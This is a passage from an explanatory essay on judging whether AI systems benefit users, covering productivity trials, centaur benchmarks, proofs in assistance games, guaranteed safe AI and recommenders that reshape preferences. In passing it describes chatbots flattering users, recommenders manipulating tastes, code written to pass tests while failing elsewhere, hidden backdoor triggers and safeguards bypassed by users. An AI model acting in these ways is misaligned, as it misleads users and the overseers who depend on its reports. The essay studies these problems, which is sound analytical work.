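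METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

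Asking people how much they have gained is easier, but the first trial gives us reason to distrust their answers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects the highest estimates are exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistakes, gave lower estimates than any other group it examined.

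Even a correct measure of time saved on one task can exaggerate the benefit if other parts of the work take as long as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers who had adopted all three produced, relative to what would be expected without them:

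| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and giving people a finished program. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since somebody still has to review the changes and prepare the release. In their model, code and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code can do little to replace the effort of later stages. If the two inputs have equal weight, and *x* is the amount of code relative to its old level while human effort stays the same, output relative to its old level is

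output = (½ *x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would give a ceiling as long as the later stage needs some human effort.

The researchers then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't show which.

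This was not a randomised trial. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, making it look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and by checking that the same method didn't find false effects for tools without AI. They also had no data on companies' internal software, where a gain in code might be worth more or less than in an app store.

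The average also hides differences between users. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which less experienced developers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced developers. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains for less active developers. The two results are compatible, since an experienced developer may write code only occasionally, but neither supports giving a coding tool a single score for all users.

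### Benchmarks for people and machines together

Some researchers want joint results to become a standard measure. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The designers of such a test have to specify who takes part, what the person and the machine can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, writes the result as

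*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the machine's computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. Then *f*(*K*, *L*) − *f*(0, *L*) is the person's gain from having the machine, and *f*(*K*, *L*) − *f*(*K*, 0) is the machine's gain from having the person. In the medical trial, the first was about zero for choosing a course of action, if the control group serves as the baseline. The second was at least 12 percentage points below zero. The formula also allows for the possibility that one system is better for a nurse with two minutes per patient and another for a nurse with twenty.

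Besides the result of the task, Kulveit and colleagues would measure what people learn, how hard they have to concentrate, whether they rely on the machine when they should, and how well the person and machine together recover from mistakes. These are sensible measures, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each. On Russell's definition, the weights should come from the person using the machine. A student, for example, may care much more about learning than a clerk with a deadline does.

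Both groups also hope that joint benchmarks will turn research away from replacing workers, which is a different aim from benefiting the user. A washing machine benefits its owner most when she has least to do, so a benchmark that gave credit for her help with the washing would measure the benefit wrongly. A joint score fits Russell's definition only if it allows the person to contribute nothing when that suits her best.

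The main objection to joint trials is that they are slow and expensive. Researchers have to obtain ethical approval, recruit people and pay them, whereas they can run an automated benchmark overnight. By the time the results appear, the machine may be obsolete. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, when newer models had surpassed all three they tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will do better.

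Machine-only tests give some information about joint results, but they don't predict them well enough to make the objection decisive. A model that can't recognise meningitis is unlikely to help a patient recognise it, and Demirer and colleagues found that gains in coding activity grew with each generation of tools and followed the launches of major models. But these gains were a poor guide to how many people used the resulting apps. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

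Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but their record as substitutes is mixed. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulated results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict those in which they would name a relevant condition. In the Minecraft study, the assistant that did better with simulated people also did better with real ones. Its simulated builder had learned from recordings of people doing the same task, and the researchers had compared its speed and choices with those of real people. The simulated patients were general-purpose models told to act as patients. Building a house also depends less on what a person thinks to mention than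 getting medical advice does.

Kulveit and colleagues propose machine-only benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users while designers are still changing the system, and real participants before an important release. This is reasonable if designers check their simulated users against real ones in each new field. They also suggest that laboratories cut costs by sharing platforms and recruiting participants in bulk, as drug companies do for clinical trials.

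METR ran into the problem that people who rely on AI don't want to be in the control group, and money will not solve it. A clinic could avoid this problem by comparing a new system with its current one for a few weeks, using its own nurses. That would measure the gain over the current tool, but not whether the nurses would be better off without either. Finding that out would require some nurses to work without AI, and METR expects such volunteers to become harder to find as the tools improve.

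## What does a proof of benefit assume, and can it cover a real system?

Trials with real users are slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to prove in advance that a machine will benefit people. The value of such a proof depends on whether it is about a mathematical game, a piece of code or the machine in somebody's home.

### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose a company sells a heating controller that learns what temperature its owner likes. The company might cite a theorem about an idealised game, such as the result that the best pair of policies in an assistance game has an average benefit of at least zero. The theorem holds for the game even if the controller plays it badly.

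A proof about a program covers the controller's actual code. An engineer writes a specification, for example that the code never sets the boiler's target water temperature above 60 degrees, and proves that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts by experts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such a proof covers only the properties in the specification, so it wouldn't show whether the helicopter was useful to anybody.

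A statistical bound comes from a record of use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) reason that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The bound also lapses if conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers, once used to autonomous cars, might become more aggressive around them.

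Engineers can get a stronger bound by combining parts. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the radar, both miss the same pedestrian at least one time in 10,000.

Finally, the company could write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can include theorems, code proofs and test results, but somebody has to judge whether together they support the conclusion.

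### What the benefit theorem takes for granted

The theorem about assistance games applies to a real controller only if the prior includes the owner's actual objective, the model of the human is right, the machine solves the game, and its model of the world is accurate.

To see what happens when one of these assumptions is false, suppose a morning in a room at exactly the right temperature is worth 10 to the owner, and a morning in a room that is d degrees off is worth 10 − d². She can get the temperature right by hand, but the effort subtracts 1, so the no-assistance baseline is 9. The controller has a dial for her to turn, and its prior covers every whole number of degrees from 18 to 22.

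| What is wrong | She wants | She gets | Value | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20° | 20° | 10 | +1 |
| Prior: it stops at 22° | 24° | 22° | 6 | −3 |
| Human model: she turns the dial to 22° because she thinks the room will warm up faster | 20° | 22° | 6 | −3 |
| Solution: the software starts heating too late | 20° | 18° | 6 | −3 |
| World model: the sensor reads 3° too high | 20° | 17° | 1 | −8 |

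The theorem assumes that the machine stays idle whenever that is best. A controller with a bad sensor estimates that its plan is worth 10 when it is worth 1, so it runs when it should have left the heating to her. The late-starting controller never found the best plan.

More evidence can't correct a prior that rules out the true objective, because Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities and an objective that starts at zero stays there. If the owner wants 24° and keeps turning the dial up, a controller whose prior stops at 22° assigns more and more probability to 22°, the nearest objective its prior allows. Carey's sign error had a similar effect, since the correct reward was not among the faulty machine's candidates.

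Some of these assumptions are easy to check or fix. A second thermometer would expose the bad sensor, and an engineer could widen the prior to run from 10° to 35°. Making sure the machine solves the game is harder, and a standard learning method failed to solve it in the Minecraft study. The human model is the hardest of the four to check, because watching people may never reveal whether it's right.

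### Why behaviour can't separate aims from mistakes

When the owner sets the dial to 22°, the controller could explain it in several ways:

- She wants 22° and knows how to get it.
- She wants 20° and overshoots.
- She doesn't care about the temperature and turns the dial out of habit.
- She hates 22° and always does the opposite of what would serve her.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is completely general. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all of the person's biases and errors. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. They also assume that the machine already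 knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Asking her doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the machine needs an assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would not tell the machine what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the explanation that she wants nothing and just behaves this way contains hardly anything else. It is therefore simpler than a realistic explanation, which also lists her aims and biases. The explanation that she wants the exact opposite of her real aims and always fails to get it is about as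 long as the realistic one, because a short program can reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish between these two explanations.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The realistic explanation would be the shortest in an odd enough language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the language is "reasonable", but acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means.

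They also draw on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could serve a person. Regret is the difference between what the machine achieves for the person and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

Machines can escape these results only by starting with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern people's aims or rationality and can't be established by observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as random and so goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose the controller considers only 20° and 22°, and assumes that the owner picks the wrong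 one 27% of the time. Each morning she picks 22°, the controller multiplies the odds that she wants it by about 2.7. If she actually wants 20° but picks 22° ten mornings in a row, the odds grow by a factor of more than 20,000, and the controller becomes almost certain that she wants 22°.

Inference from behaviour still works well on many well-specified problems, as Armstrong and Mindermann accept. But a proof of benefit has to assume a model of the human, and data from the controller isn't enough to verify that model.

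### Objectives that leave something out

A designer can easily widen a prior to cover the preferences they know about, but they may not think of everything the owner cares about. The owner may also care about boiler noise at night, and if the designer never thought of noise, no objective in the prior will include it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises an objective that omits something people value. In its example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and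 engagement quality.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that none of them can fall below zero. These starting figures are invented. If the system raises its two targets equally and lets the other two fall equally, the results are:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | Total value |
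|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designers get what they hoped for. After that, the system gives up more and more of what they left out in exchange for smaller and smaller gains in its score. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but reduces total value by 1.86, which leaves the site worse than it was at the start.

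Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen with any incomplete objective. They assume that more of each attribute is better and uses up more resources. Their condition is that, for any chosen level of value, the states that are possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually bring total value down to any level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the designers list and whichever algorithm the machine uses. If the condition fails, a machine can optimise at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

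The theorem assumes that the machine never stops and its objective never changes, and the same paper shows what happens without those assumptions. If the machine can hold constant every attribute its objective omits, gains in its score are real gains, but this is hard when there are many of them and nobody has identified them. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective as the machine works. The revision depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the value a small increase adds per unit of resources. In the website example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the others, so the designers chose the right pair. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the system, because the total is then 20, the highest possible.

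For a proof of benefit to hold, the machine must not waste resources or obstruct changes to its objective, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might destroy diversity for no gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

A machine in an assistance game has no fixed objective of this kind, but its prior can cause the same problem. If every objective in the prior omits well-being, any average of them omits it too.

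Designers can also go wrong by adding something to the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop a machine from pursuing the goal. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 100 for each delivery, and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives it 0.2 for each step it spends charging, because robots need to charge, it gets the most reward by charging forever. The designer valued charging only because it led to deliveries, so in this case the reward had to leave out charging as well as include everything the designer valued for its own sake.

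*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such errors to gaps in contracts and argues that they are fundamental, not just the result of poor engineering. A contract with a courier doesn't need to forbid driving across a neighbour's garden, because the courier already considers that wrong. The paper proposes building machines that also consider what a community regards as wrongful, which no contract or reward function could list in full.

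### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, propose a kind of proof that makes weaker promises about more realistic systems. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the machine meets the specification according to the world model.

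For a self-driving car, the world model would include the brakes, the road surface and how other drivers might move. The specification might be that the chance of hitting a pedestrian stays below some figure per hour, and the verifier would check that the car's software meets it. The method doesn't depend on how the software was built, so the software could be a neural network that nobody understands.

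One argument for this approach is that testing can miss serious flaws. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. An engineer could also plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that testers would have almost no chance of finding. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

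They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked. The lowest-ranked useful world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived rigorously from the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications range from the opinions of a panel of judges, through handwritten rules for a few simple properties, to a complete description of everything people might want in every context.

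Only a specification near the top of that range could define benefit in general, which is one reason the programme usually promises to limit harm. Another is that Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a machine can satisfy completely, because it then has no reason to push further. In the website example, the system told to maximise revenue and engagement brought them to 14.14 in total. A system told to reach 10 could have stopped there, with diversity and well-being still at 5, but somebody would have to choose the right figure.

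A limit on harm is also easier to prove because it can hold whatever people do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities, without probabilities, and checking the specification against each one. A car can keep below a speed limit however its passenger behaves, but the benefit of a travel assistant's questions depends on the passenger's answers.

Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the machine did nothing. This comparison resembles the no-assistance baseline, but a machine that always did nothing would meet the specification. To guarantee benefit, the specification would also have to require a gain, and the designers would need to know what counts as a gain for each person.

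In 2017, Russell doubted that provable restrictions could constrain superintelligent machines, comparing such restrictions to tax law, which always has loopholes. Using a world model partly addresses this objection, because the specification can prohibit an outcome, such as a person's death, without listing every action that might cause it. But the proof then depends on the model predicting the outcome correctly.

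### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Many of the world's systems are so complex or chaotic that an accurate model of them may be impossible even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

They say first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a specification that holds in the model for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

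(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

This is a sound way to calculate how much errors weaken the guarantee, but they can weaken it a lot. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its model is wrong no more than once in a million steps. The guarantee then allows up to a 3.5% chance of a violation every hour. Real cars would do better, because most errors in the model wouldn't lead to a crash, but the proof can't show that.

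Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need a good understanding of the world, so if such systems are possible, good models are too. This is less convincing, because a dangerous machine could get by with a rough plan and correct it as it went along, while a safety proof must cover every course that events might take. The machine's understanding might also be encoded in a network that nobody can audit.

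The last reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and probably the best argument for the programme. If an engineer writes down the assumption that the road is dry, another engineer can object to it. But writing down enough assumptions doesn't necessarily produce a strong guarantee.

The most ambitious version of the idea would derive world models from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, when discussing how to make the calculations manageable by building models from smaller ones. Scientists do this when they treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and molecules as collections of atoms. Present theories of physics are accurate enough for nearly anything an AI system might do. But whether a molecule is poisonous depends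 on the state of human cells, which nobody can work out from the laws of physics. Engineers would have to measure such facts, and their measurements would contain the usual errors.

These difficulties are much smaller for narrow systems. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, and can often prove that a robot will avoid collisions in a known setting. To prove that a chatbot will never give harmful advice, they would need a model that predicts what each listener will do with the advice. They could avoid this by requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

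### What a British programme learned

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids. This was meant to build agreement that powerful systems should affect the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

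The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a funding round for teams that would train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, because general-purpose systems were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without his money. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the round to software tools for modelling and proof. It later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

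Ammann's plan of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects with a total of £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme has had little time to produce results and is due to end in late 2027.

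In effect, ARIA has moved from proving things about what AI systems do in the world to proving things about the software they write. The new problem is easier because a program's world model is mostly the definition of its programming language, which is exact. It also requires less trust in the AI, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. An AI system can search for a long and difficult proof while a small, trusted program checks it. An AI system could cheat more easily by writing code that passes a set of tests and fails elsewhere than by getting a false proof past the checker, which would be much harder.

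Ammann writes that people still have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they have to read and understand. She also wants affected groups to have a say in what risks a specification allows. A proof also has to be about the system that is running. A regulator can learn little about the current version of a firewall from a valid proof about last month's version.

### Safety cases for systems that nobody can prove safe

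Developers can't currently prove that a general-purpose AI system won't cause serious harm, let alone that it will be beneficial. A safety case is more realistic. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

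Development includes training, so a developer might have to make such a case before there is a finished system to test. The argument would then have to rely on evidence from smaller models, the security of the computers, and a plan for stopping training if something went wrong. These are weaker grounds than tests of the system itself, but a case written after training would come too late to prevent harm during it.

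Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to contain numbers, such as a maximum frequency for accidents of a given size, so that society can set a clear limit. A developer that can't justify a number could still make its case in words, but a reviewer would find it harder to tell when the argument had failed.

The heating company could write a good safety case now. It could prove that the code never overheats the water, report how often the sensor fails, and explain why a cold room is not dangerous for most owners. To make a case for benefit, the company would also need everything in the earlier table. It would have to justify its assumption about how people turn dials, which it can't do from the dial readings alone, and compare the controller with what owners did before they bought it.

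Who writes the case would also matter. The developers that *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers don't include companies that build products on somebody else's model. That division suits a danger that lies mostly in the model, such as an ability to help with weapons, but it suits benefit less well because the company that makes the product chooses the users and designs the form they fill in. The model's developer may know nothing about either.

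## Is benefit the same as satisfying people's preferences?

Russell defines benefit as the satisfaction of people's preferences, meaning their preferences among complete futures rather than their wishes of the moment. By this measure, a smoker who wants a cigarette now but would much rather live to ninety is worse off with a machine that keeps bringing cigarettes.

Benefit could instead be defined by a fixed list of things that are good for people, such as health, friendship and freedom, which designers could build machines to supply. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism comes close to this when it calls for technology that accords with human values and needs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell goes further and asks for machines that will respond to people's values "whatever they are", because people can't necessarily put those values into words. Like any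 other fixed objective, a designer's list would leave something out. It would also impose one idea of a good life on users who have others.

### Mistaken and adapted preferences

Russell distinguishes what people prefer from what they do, so the fact that people often choose things that are bad for them is not by itself an objection to his preference-based account of benefit. In his example, a chess player makes a move that leads to certain defeat. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose, while one that accounted for how people think would infer that the move was a mistake.

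The objection that the preferences themselves may be at fault is harder to answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values, their reasons and what their circumstances allow. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Suppose a woman who grew up where girls never went to school sincerely tells a tutoring system that she doesn't want lessons. A system that followed her preferences would not teach her.

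One remedy is to satisfy the preferences she would have if she knew more. The system could explain what lessons might lead to, and if she then wanted them, it would have filled a gap in her knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution and suggest that a machine might work out what people would want after more thought. But she might hear all of it and still say no. She could be refusing because of what she values or because she has lived her whole life without the option, and more information won't necessarily show which.

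Some preferences are also incomplete. A student choosing between careers in music and law may consider neither better without considering them equal, since a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't make her prefer it. A reward function has to give each career a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal, and neither describes her preferences accurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer.

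The objection to reward functions doesn't apply equally everywhere. People are usually willing to weigh price against quality when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they travel, and a single number can represent these tradeoffs well enough. The self-driving car and the travel assistant in the earlier examples involve tradeoffs of this kind. The objection matters much more for an assistant that helps somebody run her whole life for years, because her preferences will change in that time and the assistant may cause those changes.

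### A recommender that changes its user

Suppose a man spends every evening watching documentaries, each worth 6 to him. Without a recommender he would find them himself, so the no-assistance baseline is also 6. A video site's recommender starts showing him celebrity quarrels, which are worth 3 to him. After ten evenings his tastes change. Quarrels are now worth 9 to him and documentaries only 2. The totals for a year, using invented figures, are:

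| Tastes used to score the year | Documentaries all year | Quarrels all year |
|---|---|---|
| His old tastes | 2,190 | 1,095 |
| His new tastes | 730 | 3,285 |
| Whatever tastes he has each evening | 2,190 | 3,225 |

If the site reported that his satisfaction rose from 6 to 9, it would be comparing scores on two different scales, because the 6 is based on his old tastes and the 9 on his new ones. The recommender has made each evening 3 points worse by his old tastes and 7 points better by his new ones.

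Russell asked in 2022 whether a machine should serve the person who exists now, the person who will exist in 2035, or some average over time. Averaging doesn't help here. If both sets of tastes have equal weight, documentaries score 4 and quarrels score 6, so the average favors quarrels, even though the new tastes are included only because the recommender created them.

The assistance game can't settle the question, since the person's objective, θ, stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, change the game so that the machine's action can alter θ as well as the state of the world. The transition rule becomes

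*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

the probability of the next state and the next objective, given the present ones and the machine's action *a*. Each objective has its own reward function, *R*_θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every objective the person could come to have. The viewer's case is ambiguous, because his old tastes favour documentaries every evening and his new ones favour quarrels every evening.

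A recommender that adds up clicks is scoring each evening by the viewer's tastes at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Changing his tastes lowers the score by 3 points an evening for ten evenings, then raises it by 3 points on every later evening, so it increases the total if the recommender plans more than 20 evenings ahead. The recommender needs no intention to manipulate him, because his tastes are just another part of its environment that affects the total.

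Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of problems with two possible objectives, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the machine plans far enough ahead. A shorter planning period would therefore protect the viewer, but a system that plans only one step ahead will use misleading headlines, because they attract clicks immediately and the loss of the user's trust comes later. Avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

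### Which tastes should count?

The simplest way to stop the machine from profiting by the change is to hold the person's original objective fixed. The recommender would then score quarrels at 3 for ever and go on showing documentaries. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others. Applied to the viewer, assuming that his tastes would have stayed the same without the recommender, the eight rules give these results:

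| Rule | How it scores the viewer's evenings | Does the recommender switch him to quarrels? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By his tastes that evening | Yes, if it plans more than 20 evenings ahead |
| Final | By his tastes at the end of the year | Yes |
| Initial | By his tastes at the start | No |
| Natural shifts | By the tastes he would have had without the recommender | No |
| Constrained real-time | By his tastes that evening, while forbidding any influence on how they develop | No |
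| Myopic | By his tastes that evening, ignoring all later ones | No |
| Privileged | By whichever tastes the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous | By every set of tastes he could have, requiring that none score him worse than if the machine did nothing | No |

The final rule resembles the usual last stage of chatbot training, because people rate responses only after reading them. It gives the machine the most freedom to influence people, because nothing they thought beforehand counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why chatbots flatter. Training may reward responses that win approval by praising the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a conversation leaves a user pleased with a bad business plan, the user's high rating reflects tastes and beliefs that the conversation produced.

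Most of the rules protect the viewer, but all of them have drawbacks. Holding his original tastes fixed would also trap him in them. If he later lost interest in documentaries for reasons of his own, the recommender would ignore this and might even try to change him back. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants on the first day. If the patient endorses unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, when he might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again each month may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him thinking this way, he may repeat his first answer.

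A fixed objective doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition pushes him into becoming a poet. He then discovers that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because it still serves his original ambition.

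The fixed objective is less rigid than it sounds, because Russell is describing preferences about "complete futures." At the start of the year, the viewer may care about how he changes as well as what he watches. He might welcome a future in which a friend slowly teaches him to enjoy opera, and dislike one in which a website teaches him to enjoy quarrels. A machine that served those preferences could let him develop. But few people have decided in advance which changes they would welcome, and Russell points out that newborn babies have nothing like an adult's preferences. Russell also says it is hard to explain how changing one's preferences can be rational, since it makes a person less likely to do what he now wants his future self to do.

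The other protective rules tend to make the machine overly cautious. Under both natural shifts and constrained real-time, it doesn't try to help people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The unambiguous rule allows some help. It would permit a better documentary, worth 7 by the viewer's old tastes and 3 by his new ones, because the documentary scores higher than his usual choice by both. But when his possible tastes conflict strongly, the only policy the rule permits may be to do nothing.

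No formula using only these scores can give the right answer every time. If the programmes are swapped, a man who watches quarrels, which are worth 6 to him, starts seeing documentaries, which are worth 3 to him at first and 9 after he has changed. The scores are the same as before, but many people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence seem welcome. The cases must differ in something the scores leave out, such as whether the man knew what was happening, whether he could have stopped it, and what the new taste does to the rest of his life.

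Neither the 9 based on the viewer's new tastes nor the 3 based on his old ones settles whether he benefited. The 9 is weak evidence because the recommender produced the tastes behind it. The 3 is a good reason to object, since he never agreed to the change, but he could overrule it later if he understood how his tastes had changed and still preferred the new ones. To claim that he benefited, the site would at least have to tell him about the change.

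Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on a similar thought, proposing to align a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant and to treat the user's preferences as information it needs to do the job. Such an assistant would let a person's values grow through reflection or new experience and would avoid manipulating them. This seems closer to what people want from a human adviser than any of the eight rules. However, it relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence that nobody has defined precisely, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the standards.

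### Measuring what people are able to do

Sen and Nussbaum's own alternative was to ask what people are able to do and be, instead of how satisfied they are. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this capability approach into a formal test for AI systems. They start with a way of living, *b*, which depends on a person's resources *x*, her characteristics *c*, the society she lives in *s*, and the way she uses what she has, *f*:

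*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

For example, reading novels takes books, eyesight, literacy and perhaps a library that will admit her. They then define:

- *Q*, all the ways of living open to her;
- *Q**, those in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, such as health, practical reason, friendship and control over her surroundings;
- *v*(*b*), a list of scores showing how well a way of living serves each of her considered goals;
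- *M*, the ways of living in *Q* that no other beats, where beating means being at least as good for every goal and better for one.

An AI system may interact with her only if two conditions hold. *Q** must not become empty, so she must still have some way to live above the minimum. And for every way of living *b* that was in *M*, she must still have an option *b*′ with

*v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*) for every goal.

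These conditions only make the interaction permissible. To give her a meaningful benefit, the system must either improve her basic capabilities or meet the second condition and give her something strictly better than one of her best options. A system that improves her options only as judged by her everyday preferences, which London and Heidari write as *u*, gives a weak benefit. Their example is a smart speaker that lets people play music without picking up a phone, which is convenient but does little to advance most users' plans in life.

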